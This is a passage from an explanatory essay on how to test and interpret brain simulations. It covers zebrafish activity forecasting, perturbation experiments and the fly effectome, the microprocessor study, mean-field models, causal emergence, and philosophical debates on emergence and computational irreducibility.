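A simulation can be tested by having it predict a new recording, since a stored recording doesn't help with that. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) sets this kind of test for most of a vertebrate's brain. It uses data from one six-day-old larval zebrafish, held in place above a projector that showed it moving stripes, flashes and other patterns. Electrodes on the tail picked up the fish's attempts to swim, and in some conditions these attempts moved the pattern. A microscope scanned the brain every 0.914 seconds for about two hours and recorded the activity of 71,721 neurons.

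A model receives either the last 4 scans (under 4 seconds) or the last 256 (about 4 minutes) and forecasts the next 32 (about half a minute). Its score is the average absolute difference between the forecast and the real activity, so lower is better. For most of the nine conditions, modellers can train on the first 70 percent of the data and tune on the next 10 percent, and the model is scored on the rest. One condition, in which the two sides of the fish's view turn light or dark, is excluded from training altogether.

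The score should be compared with a baseline, because even a forecast of "no change" has a small error for any neuron that is mostly quiet. Lueckmann and colleagues use two simple baselines. The mean baseline repeats each neuron's recent average. The stimulus baseline uses the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the same stimulus pattern. Neither accounts for how neurons affect one another.

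Most of the original models beat both baselines on average, but not by enough to suggest that the problem is nearly solved. When models saw only 4 scans and had to forecast 32 steps ahead, 53 of 120 runs beat the stimulus baseline. The best model with this short history was a network that worked directly on the three-dimensional video. Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* that its error one step ahead was about 8 percent lower than that of the best model that used a separate activity trace for each neuron. This advantage almost disappeared with the long history.

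Immer and colleagues also ran a check similar to a rewired control. They drew each neuron's activity at its position in the video, then did the same after randomly swapping the neurons' positions. The error rose about 2 percent, from 0.0267 to 0.0272. The video model therefore uses the arrangement of the neurons, but it can forecast almost as well without it.

A model can forecast brain activity well and still be wrong about how neurons affect each other. One of the models in *ZAPBench*, called Time-Mix, forecasts each neuron using only that neuron's own past. With the long history, it scored near the top, about as well as the video model. But silencing a neuron in Time-Mix has no effect on any other neuron, so the model is wrong about every connection in the brain.

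A correct model can also predict badly. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* used a simulated zebrafish, so the true equations could be tested. Without the visual input, the activity died away, and the forecast was worse than the mean baseline. The paper recommends giving models the activity of the sensory neurons and scoring them on the neurons further along, mainly with new kinds of stimulus or perturbations. Its best model without wiring was nearly perfect on new stretches of familiar stimuli but much worse on an unfamiliar stimulus, where the best model with wiring remained much more accurate.

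AI systems have since improved the forecasts. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a language model that repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. One of its programs beat every earlier method on ZAPBench, including the video model, at all forecast lengths except one step ahead, where a second program did best. Each program trained in under two hours on one graphics processor, while the video model needed 36 hours on 16 more powerful ones. *Aster* (2026) reports that another AI system matched the video model's one-step error of 0.0182 with 190 times less computing.

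Aygün and colleagues also asked their system for a more biological model. This model gives each neuron its own Hodgkin-Huxley equations, adjusts them according to the neuron's recent activity, and then applies a learned correction for the influence of other neurons. It performed about as well as the original models that used activity traces, but worse than the video model. So realistic cell equations have not yet improved forecasts on this benchmark.

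None of these results uses the fish's connectome, the map of its brain's wiring. Lueckmann and colleagues imaged the same brain with an electron microscope after recording its activity, but in February 2026 members of the team still described the map's release as upcoming. The map should allow a very good test of how much knowing the wiring helps prediction, because it will come from the same animal as the recorded activity.

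Even then, ZAPBench will cover only one fish. Training the video model on eight other fish first didn't improve it, although adding 14 percent more data from the ZAPBench fish did. Nobody knows how low a model's error could get, either, because some of the brain's activity is random or depends on smells, sounds and chemical signals that the microscope didn't record.

### Predicting the effect of perturbations

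A perturbation is a stronger test because it disrupts the patterns that let a model forecast activity without representing its causes. Time-Mix, for example, would fail to predict one neuron's response to the activation of another.

Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, give a good example from the fly. The wiring diagram showed two types of neuron, TuTuA1 and TuTuA2, arranged as mirror images. Each receives input from one type of object-detecting neuron and inhibits the other. This suggested a switch between the two detectors, and connections with neurons that control aggression suggested that an aggressive state would affect the switch. Experimenters then triggered aggression with light and found that the behaviour depended on the switch.

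This result supports the wiring of that circuit, but many different equations for its cells would have predicted the same thing. A wrong model can also do well if most perturbations have no effect, because a prediction of no effect will usually be correct. And a model that is right about every neuron on its own may still be wrong about pairs, for the reasons we saw with feedback.

We could test a model more thoroughly if we knew how strongly every neuron affects every other. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose measuring this in the fly. They call the result the effectome, which is the table of weights in a linear model like the one Creamer and colleagues fitted to the worm.

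Undisturbed recordings can give the wrong weights, even with unlimited data. Suppose neuron X has no effect on neuron Y, but both receive an input Z that nobody records. An experimenter also drives X with a laser, L, whose brightness varies at random:

X = L + Z

Y = β·X + Z

The true effect β is zero. If L and Z vary by the same amount, a straight line fitted to Y against X has a slope of 0.5, so X seems to excite Y. The laser gives us a way around this. Because the experimenter controls it, L has nothing to do with Z, and

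β = cov(L, Y) / cov(L, X)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely two quantities vary together. Here Y doesn't follow the laser at all, so the formula correctly gives zero. Statisticians call L an instrumental variable.

The number of weights makes this difficult. Pospisil and colleagues simulated 121,327 neurons, which have almost 15 billion possible effects on one another. But only about 0.01 percent of pairs in the fly's brain, roughly 1.5 million, share a synapse, so they use the connectome as a starting assumption. They assume that the effect is very close to zero for a pair without a synapse. For a pair with synapses, they assume an effect proportional to the synapse count, with a sign based on the transmitter, and leave more room for the data to change it.

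For example, take a pair with no synapse, and let the starting assumption be zero with a variance of 0.01. If a short experiment suggests an effect of 0.5 but with a variance of 1, the combined estimate is

0.5 × 0.01/(0.01 + 1) ≈ 0.005

so the method treats the apparent effect as noise. With a thousand times more data, the variance of the measurement falls to 0.001 and the estimate rises to 0.45. Enough data can therefore overrule the connectome. But if the effect were real and came from a neuropeptide, a short experiment would miss it.

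In simulations, using the connectome reduced the error at least tenfold for the same amount of data, even when Pospisil and colleagues deliberately made the map somewhat wrong. But nobody can yet stimulate and record every neuron in a fly independently, so experimenters would have to work on a few neurons at a time and combine results from many flies. If each fly gave the effects of ten neurons, covering all 121,327 would take about 12,000 flies. If all neurons of a type behave alike, covering the roughly 8,400 types would take about 840 flies.

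Pospisil and colleagues suggest starting with the circuits that probably matter most. They look for eigenvectors of the connectome, which are patterns of activity that keep their shape and grow or shrink by a fixed factor, the eigenvalue, at each step. Some patterns also rotate. The strongest patterns involve fairly few neurons, so experimenters could study them one at a time. We could learn about some important circuits with little work, but a handful of them wouldn't account for the whole brain, because the thousandth eigenvalue is still about a tenth of the largest.

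The effectome would also have some of the weaknesses of the worm's signal map. The effectome is linear, and a hungry fly may need different weights from a fed one. Calcium imaging is also slow. At 30 images a second, the images are 33 ms apart, while a strong connection in the fly-brain model passes on a spike in about 3 ms. A signal could cross around ten synapses between two images, so some effects that looked direct would be indirect.

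### Beating a rewired control

A model can predict the effects of perturbations well for reasons unrelated to its wiring, such as a helpful interface or flexible fitting. Comparing it with rewired controls tests for this. The comparison is most useful as part of a perturbation test, because beating the controls there shows both that the model's predictions are right and that they depend on the real connections.

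Using more shuffled networks as controls makes it less likely that the real network will beat them all by chance. If the wiring made no difference, the real network would still beat a single shuffled one half the time. It would beat all of 19 shuffled networks 1 time in 20, and all of 99 only 1 time in 100. Each control should also go through the same tuning as the real network. Otherwise the real network may win only because somebody chose the settings to suit it.

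A wrong model can still outperform a rewired control. Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly did so easily, although a hand-written rule computed its turns. Fully shuffling a network's connections destroys the layers that carry signals from the senses to the muscles, along with the finer details, so even a poor model of the real network may do better.

Gentler shuffles are more informative. We could swap partners only among neurons of the same type, which would preserve the number of connections between each pair of types. If the model did just as well after this, the test would support the diagram of cell types but not the individual connections. For a repetitive circuit like the fly's motion detectors, the shuffle would also have to keep the columns intact, or it would mix up different parts of the image.

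### A convincing test for a whole fly

Nobody could currently check a simulation neuron by neuron against Hayworth's standard for an uploaded fly. Pospisil and colleagues point out that whole-brain imaging is possible in flies, but that single neurons are still hard to tell apart because their fibres are packed so densely. A realistic test would have to rely on samples.

The modellers should freeze the model, including its interface with the body, and publish its predictions before anyone does the experiments. Somebody else should then choose the neurons at random from all the types that experimenters can target. If the modellers choose, they will pick well-studied pathways, where they already know the answers and have had the chance to correct the model's mistakes.

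Two hundred neuron types would be a reasonable number to test. If the model's true success rate were 80 percent, a sample of this size would usually measure it to within about 6 percentage points. The experimenters would activate and silence each type in both hungry and fed flies, and test some pairs of types together. They would record what the fly does and how strongly other neurons respond. Recording only whether neurons respond would be a weaker test, because a model could be mostly right by always predicting no response.

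A brain simulation's predictions should be compared with those of a baseline that predicts no change, a baseline that predicts the average response to any perturbation, and networks whose connections have been fully or gently shuffled. Tests with a body should also include a fly whose brain sends a constant signal, because a constant signal was enough to replace the mushroom body in Minnick and colleagues' study of food search.

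Researchers should also test the simulated fly in surroundings they did not use to build or tune it. It should stop, turn, groom and feed about as often as real flies do. When it is hungry or experimenters silence some of its neurons, these habits should change in the same direction as they would in a real fly. It doesn't have to turn at the same moment as a particular fly, because small differences between the two can grow.

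Because real flies differ from one another, the pass mark should depend on how well measurements from one group of flies predict those from another. Creamer and colleagues used this comparison for the worm. A whole-fly simulation would be convincing if it came close to that level for randomly chosen neurons and clearly beat every competing model. If it did so only for taste and feeding, it would be a good model of those functions but not of the whole fly.

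## Why a working simulation is not yet an explanation

If a simulated fly passed such a test, we could silence one of its neurons and see what happens, but we wouldn't know why from the result alone. Somebody could simulate even the two-cell circuit perfectly for years and never find the inequalities that explain when its cells alternate.

It's hard to judge how well a method explains an animal's brain, because nobody knows the right explanation in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying neuroscience's standard methods to a computer chip that engineers already understand.

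### Looking for the explanation of a chip

They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other enthusiasts had dissolved the casings of several chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and their connections. Because a transistor's response to its inputs is known exactly, this wiring diagram was enough to build a simulation that runs the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

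Engineers explain the chip in layers. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores that hold one number each). The adding circuit is made of one-bit adders, each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead anyone to this explanation.

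"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled the transistors of a simulated chip one at a time and checked whether each of three video games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. But 186 transistors were each necessary for exactly one game, so a researcher might conclude that the chip has "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

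Suppose, for example, that disabling a transistor stops an adder from carrying. The chip then gets 1 + 1 wrong, because in binary 01 + 01 = 10, and without the carry the result is 00. It still gets 1 + 2 right, because 01 + 10 = 11 needs no carry. If only one game needs a carry before it draws its first frame, only that game fails, although the transistor has nothing to do with the game's content.

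The other methods also found real patterns that were easy to misread:

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Groups that store data or control the registers | How these groups compute anything |
| Tuning curves, which plot a transistor's activity against the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong preferences for certain brightnesses | These transistors don't directly set the brightness |
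| Average activity of a region | Rhythms that look like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | What the chip does with the data |

Jonas and Kording also tried Granger causality, which tests whether the past values of one signal help predict another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. But for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and for *Donkey Kong* it wrongly indicated that two independent parts of the decoder communicate.

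These methods mostly relate a part's activity to the game or to the activity of other parts, but the explanation depends on intermediate steps that all the games share, such as adding and storing numbers. Jonas and Kording think a better theory would have helped, because anyone who suspected the chip contained adders could have looked for them.

### How far a chip resembles a brain

An obvious objection is that a chip is not an evolved brain. Jonas and Kording agree that we should be careful about generalising from one to the other. They list many differences, including that a neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, that brains do much more in parallel, and that a small team designed the chip within a few years.

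Some of the differences make brains easier to study. A processor runs whatever program is in its memory, so we shouldn't expect any transistor to be specific to one game. A fly's neurons often have more specific jobs. The neuron MN9 lifts the proboscis whatever else the fly is doing, and silencing has correctly identified several neurons that a thirsty fly needs to respond to water. A method that fails on the chip may therefore still work on a fly's feeding circuit.

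The games were also difficult behaviours to study, because each combines many computations. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They kept the games because biologists can rarely get an animal to use only one kind of computation, although a simple reflex comes closer to that than *Space Invaders*.

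Other differences make brains harder to understand than the chip. The chip has one type of transistor and no randomness, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. Evolved circuits also tend to keep working when something changes, whereas 44 percent of the chip's transistors are necessary for every game. Srinivasan and Stevens (2011), in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, discuss a finding that the mechanisms behind this robustness in evolved circuits make Granger causality fail.

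The study is therefore good evidence that complete data and standard methods don't guarantee an explanation. It is much weaker evidence against any particular method in neuroscience, especially when experimenters use that method to test a specific hypothesis about a narrow behaviour.

### Simulating a mammal's cortex

Neuroscientists have disagreed for years about how much to spend on large simulations while explanations are still missing. Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to reconstruct rodent cortex in a computer, cell by cell. This project produced the model of rat cortex that Nolte and colleagues restarted from a saved state. Markram then led the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission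 that criticised the project's narrow approach and its management. The project later changed its leadership and focused more on shared software and data.

Part of the dispute was about timing, since too many of the numbers such a model needs were unknown. Another objection is that even with every number right, a perfect copy of a brain would be as complicated as the brain itself, so a person who didn't understand the brain wouldn't understand the copy either.

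*The scientific case for brain simulations* (Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues, 2019) argues that simulations will probably be indispensable for connecting single neurons to whole brain systems. A hypothesis may concern the connections between cells, while the available measurement is an electrical signal from thousands of cells at once. To test the hypothesis, researchers have to calculate the signal it predicts, which for a large recurrent network means simulating the network. The paper calls for simulators that can run many competing models at different levels of detail, and that predict electrical, magnetic and optical measurements as well as spikes. On this view, a simulator is a tool for testing explanations and doesn't have to be an explanation itself.

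Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of the mouse's visual cortex that the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, built from about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. Other researchers later used it to calculate where electric current should enter and leave the cells at different depths of the cortex. The results disagreed with recordings, but the match improved after they adjusted connection strengths and added feedback connections. They couldn't have made this comparison with a model of firing rates alone without extra assumptions about the cells.

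The objection about complexity is right about a simulation that people only watch, but a simulation is also very easy to experiment on. For example, Nolte and colleagues could test the role of feedback by removing it from their model. Modellers can also simplify a working simulation step by step and see when it stops working. If a result remains after they remove every ion channel except two, those two are a good place to look for the explanation.

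Recent simulations are much larger. In November 2025, the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo described a simulation of a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The Allen Institute's *one of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the simulation in a resting state and describes each neuron as having many compartments. The university suggests using it to study how damage spreads in diseases such as Alzheimer's.

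So far, the simulation has mainly shown that a computer can handle a model of this size. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He thinks simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain are now technically feasible, but making them realistic will take far more experimental data. There is no complete mouse connectome yet, so the model's 26 billion synapses can't reproduce the wiring of any actual mouse.

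The title of *CerebroSim* (2026) gives its scale as 100 trillion synapses, which is within the usual range of estimates for a human brain. But no synapse-level map of a human brain exists, so size alone doesn't make a simulation a model of a particular person's brain.

Detailed simulations are also slow to experiment on. Bossard and colleagues report that a detailed model of rat touch cortex needs about six days on large clusters to simulate ten minutes of activity, over 800 times slower than real time. Faster computers will help, but researchers will still have to work out which of the billions of numbers in the output matter.

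### Replacing neurons with averages

Coarse-graining means replacing many small-scale variables with a few large-scale ones. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of following every molecule. A mean-field model similarly replaces a population of neurons with averages, such as their firing rate. As we saw with chaotic networks, these averages can stay predictable long after individual spikes have become unpredictable.

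Bossard and colleagues review a family of models that starts with the receptors on a neuron and ends with 68 connected brain regions. The modellers begin by working out how often a single cell fires. They treat its voltage V as fluctuating around an average in a bell curve, because the cell receives many weak, nearly independent inputs. The firing rate is then approximately

ν = P(V ≥ θ)/τ

where P(V ≥ θ) is the share of time that V would spend above the threshold θ, and τ is how long a typical fluctuation lasts.

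Suppose the threshold is 10 mV above the average voltage, the standard deviation is 5 mV and τ is 10 ms. The threshold is then two standard deviations above the average, so the voltage exceeds it 2.3 percent of the time and the cell fires about 2.3 times a second. If the standard deviation doubles, the threshold is only one standard deviation above the average, and the rate rises to about 16 times a second, even though the average voltage hasn't changed.

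Receptors determine how long each input lasts, which affects the voltage's average, its spread and how fast it fluctuates. Real neurons don't have a fixed threshold, so the modellers let the threshold θ depend on these three quantities and fit that relationship to recordings or detailed simulations. The result is a transfer function F, which gives a cell's firing rate for any steady rates of excitatory and inhibitory input.

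They then move from one cell to a population. They divide time into short bins of length T and assume that in each bin every cell fires independently with probability T·F. With 10,000 cells and a probability of 5 percent, about 500 cells fire, give or take 22. Because this variation is small, the average tells us nearly everything, and two equations can replace all the cells:

T·ν_E′ = −ν_E + F_E(ν_E, ν_I)

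T·ν_I′ = −ν_I + F_I(ν_E, ν_I)

Here ν_E and ν_I are the average firing rates of the excitatory and inhibitory cells. A third variable, W, represents the slow tiring of the excitatory cells. These equations closely resemble those of the two-cell circuit, so we can look for their steady states and test whether small disturbances grow. We couldn't do this by hand for 10,000 separate neurons.

The whole-brain version has the same three variables for each region, 204 numbers in total, with connections based on brain imaging. Changing how long receptors stay active and how strongly cells tire can produce activity like that of wakefulness, anaesthesia or deep sleep. This may explain how a drug that acts on single receptors can change the state of an entire brain. It doesn't prove that the drug works this way, because different changes at the receptors can have the same large-scale effect. The relationship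 between the brain's wiring and its activity also changes more from one state to another in the model than it does in real brains.

The reduction depends on several assumptions, which can fail:

- **The cells fire independently.** If all 10,000 cells fired together in 5 percent of the bins, the average would still be 500, but the number firing would always be 0 or 10,000. Equations that use 500 would describe a state that never occurs.
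- **The population is large.** A fly's brain has only about 17 neurons per cell type on average. With 17 cells and a 5 percent chance of firing, an average of 0.85 cells fire, give or take 0.9, so the variation is as large as the average.
- **The cells are alike.** In recordings from 30 neurons of one kind in mouse cortex, some responded strongly to the speed of voltage fluctuations and others hardly at all.
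- **Inputs change slowly.** The transfer function describes a cell that has had time to settle, so it can be wrong just after a sudden input.

Averaging can also give wrong results when the equations are nonlinear. Suppose a quantity equals the square of the activity, and the activity is 8 half the time and 12 the other half. The quantity averages 104, but squaring the average activity gives only 100. Bossard and colleagues found an error of this kind in the equation that earlier papers had used for a population's fluctuations. Correcting it changes the predicted size of the fluctuations and the conditions under which they stay stable. The error doesn't affect the whole-brain version, but only because that version leaves these equations out.

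### Two variables for a worm

A mean-field model starts with neurons and averages over them. This wouldn't work well for a worm, which has only 302 neurons, most with distinct roles. Brennan and Proekt (2019), in *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands*, instead looked for large-scale variables directly in recordings of brain activity.

They used recordings that Kato and colleagues had made of about 100 neurons in each of five worms. The worms couldn't move, so the researchers inferred movement commands from neurons known to be active when worms crawl forward, reverse or turn. Only 15 neurons could be identified with certainty in all five worms.

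Even these 15 neurons behaved differently from worm to worm. RIML, a neuron involved in reversing, had a consistent pattern within each worm during backward commands, but the pattern differed between worms. During one type of turn, its pattern was consistent across worms. Brennan and Proekt could recognise the start of a backward command from a worm's own average pattern, but did no better than chance when they used the average of the other four worms.

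They then estimated how likely each pattern of activity was to lead to each other pattern about a third of a second later. The activity moved around two loops, one mostly for forward commands and one mostly for backward commands. Two variables, the loop and the distance along it, were enough to describe a worm's position. They could use this position to identify the current command correctly 81 percent of the time in a worm whose data they had left out of the model.

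The most convincing test used 11 worms that another team had recorded. In each worm, only 8 to 13 identified neurons were also in the original data. The model predicted how long a worm would take to switch from a backward to a forward command, up to 30 seconds ahead. Across positions on the loop, the predicted and observed average times had a correlation of 0.74. Predictions based only on how long backward commands usually last did worse. Because these are average times, the correlation doesn't measure how accurately the model would predict the time of a single switch.

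The model also shows where prediction becomes difficult. Activity follows a fairly regular course well inside either loop, but chance matters more where the loops meet. Brennan and Proekt suggest that the worm makes decisions there and is most easily influenced by its senses. This is a useful partial explanation because it predicts when an input should matter most, which experimenters could test by stimulating worms at different points on the loops.

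The model doesn't explain how the neurons produce the loops, or what would happen if one of them were missing. For example, silencing the neuron AVA stops a freely moving worm from reversing. In worms held still, Kato and colleagues found that silencing AVA slightly weakened activity in two related neurons but left the order of activity intact. Without AVA, the loop apparently continues, but the worm no longer reverses. To predict this, we need to know what AVA does as well as where the worm is on the loop. The model is also based on immobilised worms, which produce repeated backward commands that freely moving worms don't.

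### Can a summary contain more information?

Brennan and Proekt's two variables are useful because they ignore differences between worms that don't affect the commands. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a stronger claim. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), he argues that a coarse description can contain more information about causes than a complete one. He calls this causal emergence.

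His measure, effective information, imagines an experimenter who puts a system into each of its n states equally often and sees where it goes next:

EI = (1/n)·Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ·log₂(pᵢⱼ/qⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of going from state i to state j, and qⱼ is the overall probability of ending in state j. The result is high when each state reliably leads to a distinct outcome.

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* uses an example with four states. From any of the first three, the system jumps at random to one of those three. If it starts in the fourth, it stays there. Every state is equally likely as an outcome, so each qⱼ is 1/4. Starting from one of the first three gives log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, and starting from the fourth gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average is

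EI = (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 ≈ 0.81 bits

We can summarize the system by calling the first three states A and the fourth B. Each always leads to itself. If the experimenter chooses A and B equally often, each outcome has a probability of 1/2 and the effective information is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits more than the full description has, because the summary leaves out the random jumps inside A. The gain grows with the number of states in A. If A contains seven states, the full description has only 0.54 bits, but the summary still has 1.

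The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the two calculations use different experiments. As Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, points out, choosing the detailed states equally often doesn't mean choosing the groups equally often. In the example, the four states each have a probability of 1/4, so A has a probability of 3/4 and B of 1/4. With these weights, the summary gives

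(3/4)·log₂(4/3) + (1/4)·log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81 bits

which is exactly the same as the full description. We can also go the other way. If the experimenter chooses each of the first three states a sixth of the time and the fourth half the time, the full description gives 1 bit too. The gain therefore comes from changing the weights between the two calculations. When the weights match, a summary can never tell us more about the future than the full state does, since anyone who knows the full state can work out the summary.

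In The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel defends the different weights by noting that we test a light switch by trying "up" and "down" equally often, without weighting the trials by how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each position. This fairly describes how people do experiments, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Hoel's. It shows that a coarse description can be better for choosing interventions, while the full description remains at least as good for prediction.

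In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), Comolatti and Hoel report that many other measures of causation also favour coarse descriptions. But as Aaronson's argument implies, overall effective information does not favour them when states are weighted by how often they naturally occur.

Another problem arises when the states inside a group behave differently. Suppose the first state could jump to the fourth 20 percent of the time, while the second and third never did. Putting the system in A would then have different effects depending on which state the experimenter used. *Causal Emergence* (2022) criticises Hoel's account because its large-scale interventions are ambiguous in this way. Hoel's revised theory, in *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026), discards groupings that don't fit the system's detailed behaviour over time. But it still gives equal weight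 to every state at each scale, so the choice of weights remains open to dispute.

For a real nervous system, it would make sense to choose the weights according to what an experimenter can do. Fly researchers can activate all the neurons of one type with light, so a description by cell type matches an experiment they can run. Worm researchers have no similarly direct way to place a worm at a chosen point on Brennan and Proekt's loops. They can activate AVA or another neuron, but where this moves the worm on the loop depends on details that the two variables leave out.

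## Whether the difficulty is one of principle

Every model described so far lacked facts about the animal, such as the strength of its connections or the peptides around its neurons. *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) gives the best-known reason to doubt that supplying all these facts would be enough. Anderson, a physicist, accepted that the same fundamental laws govern minds, bodies and everything else, but argued that being able to reduce things to simple laws doesn't mean we can rebuild the things from those laws. Anderson wrote that "Psychology is not applied biology", because each science has to find laws and concepts of its own.

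The philosopher Margaret Morrison contrasts this with the view of the physicist Steven Weinberg, who expected relatively few laws to cover everything we need to know about both the parts and the systems they form.

Anderson's main example was broken symmetry, in which the laws allow several outcomes equally but the system ends up in only one. The two-cell circuit does this when inhibition is strong enough for either cell to silence the other. Still, a short calculation was enough to find both outcomes. Anderson's argument therefore shows that rebuilding a system from its laws can fail, but not that it will fail for a worm or a fly.

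### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers call a large-scale property emergent if it depends on a system's parts but is in some sense independent of them. They disagree about what this independence consists of.

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, proposes a modest form of emergence. A large-scale state is weakly emergent if we can derive it from the outside conditions and the rules for the parts, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules one step after another. Even a being with perfect knowledge and enormous computing speed would have to go through the steps, so the requirement doesn't come from human limitations.

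Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows and changes for 1,103 steps before it settles down. The only known way to find this out is to run the game, though Bedau admits that nobody has proved there is no shortcut.

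By this definition, the alternation of the two-cell circuit isn't weakly emergent, because we can work out from two inequalities when it happens. The average firing rates of a balanced network aren't either. A single nervous system could therefore have some behaviours we can derive directly and others we can only simulate. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain also requires the large-scale states to be compressible, meaning that a shorter description can capture them. Without this requirement, patternless noise would count as emergent whenever nobody could derive it faster than by simulation.

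Strong emergence is a bolder idea. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if we couldn't deduce the truths about it from the truths about the parts, even in principle. The philosopher C. D. Broad held a view of this kind in the 1920s and thought that extra "trans-ordinal laws" connected the levels of nature. If such laws exist, a simulation that contained only the laws for the parts would leave something out, however long it ran.

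Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains apparently couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. It also seems logically possible for a world to be physically identical to ours but contain no experience. *Neurobiological emergentism* rejects this view, explains feelings as a product of ordinary biological emergence, and objects that strong emergence leads to mind-body dualism.

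This dispute matters less for predicting behaviour than for predicting feelings. Chalmers distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour. If an animal's feelings are strongly emergent but its neurons still follow the ordinary laws, a perfect simulation would predict everything the animal does, even if we couldn't deduce from it what the animal feels. The simulation would get the behaviour wrong only if the brain as a whole changed what its neurons do in ways those laws don't cover. Philosophers call this downward causation.

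Chalmers finds downward causation coherent but knows of no compelling evidence for it, and thinks quantum measurement is the most likely place to find any. Bedau calls it "uncomfortably like magic" and doubts that any thriving area of science uses it. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, thinks that weak emergence is common and that most existing arguments for strong emergence fail, but defends a strongly emergent kind of free will. This view has a serious drawback. As McLaughlin (2024) explains in *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence*, if strong emergence in Wilson's sense exists, some physical effects have no sufficient physical cause.

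Some neuroscientists see strong emergence in their own field too. The blogger Neuroskeptic reports that Turkheimer and colleagues classify two popular theories of the brain, the free energy principle and integrated information theory, as strong emergence.

An experiment could in principle test for downward causation in a nervous system. Experimenters would record every input to a neuron in a behaving animal, including the currents through its synapses and gap junctions and the chemicals around it, then isolate the neuron and give it the same inputs. If it fired the same way, apart from noise, being part of a brain would have added nothing beyond those inputs. Nobody can yet record all of a neuron's inputs at once.

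If a neuron responded differently in a brain than it does in isolation, that would be weak evidence for strong emergence, because a missed input would be a much more likely explanation. In the worm, for example, neuropeptides probably explain why other neurons respond to the neuron RID in ways not predicted from the wiring.

If a theorist derived an animal's behaviour from the equations for its cells without running a simulation, that behaviour wouldn't be weakly emergent. Brennan and Proekt's worm model predicts behaviour without simulating neurons, but they took its two loops from recordings rather than deriving them from the cell equations, so it doesn't settle whether the worm's behaviour is weakly emergent.

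### A few steps of a cellular automaton

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has a related idea, computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after a million steps much faster than running all of them. Wolfram suggested that such processes are common in nature and that this is why scientists struggle to understand complex systems. Israeli and Goldenfeld note in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that, if he is right, it is tempting to give up on solvable equations and only run simulations.

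Wolfram studied cellular automata, which are about as simple as a system with many parts can be. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule gives a new value for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. This is rule 146:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
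|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The lower row, read as a binary number, is 146. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one of its neighbours is 1.

All cells change at the same time. If every cell outside these fifteen starts at 0, the first three steps are:

| Step | Cells, with spaces after every third |
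|---|---|
| 0 | 010 111 111 111 000 |
| 1 | 100 011 111 110 100 |
| 2 | 010 101 111 100 010 |
| 3 | 000 000 111 010 101 |

The first cell, for instance, starts as 0 with a 0 on its left and a 1 on its right. That is the combination 001, so it becomes 1.

Rule 146 soon produces patterns that look random from most starting rows. Rule 128 is far easier to predict. It gives a 1 only for the combination 111, so every run of 1s loses one cell at each end per step. We can calculate that a run of 999 shrinks to a single cell after 499 steps without working through them. Nobody has a similar formula for everything rule 146 does.

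That isn't a proof that rule 146 is irreducible. Wolfram's claim that most complicated-looking rules are irreducible rested on numerical experiments. When Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote, they knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110. Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can, so a general shortcut for its long-run behaviour would also be a shortcut for every other computation.

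### Predicting less than every cell

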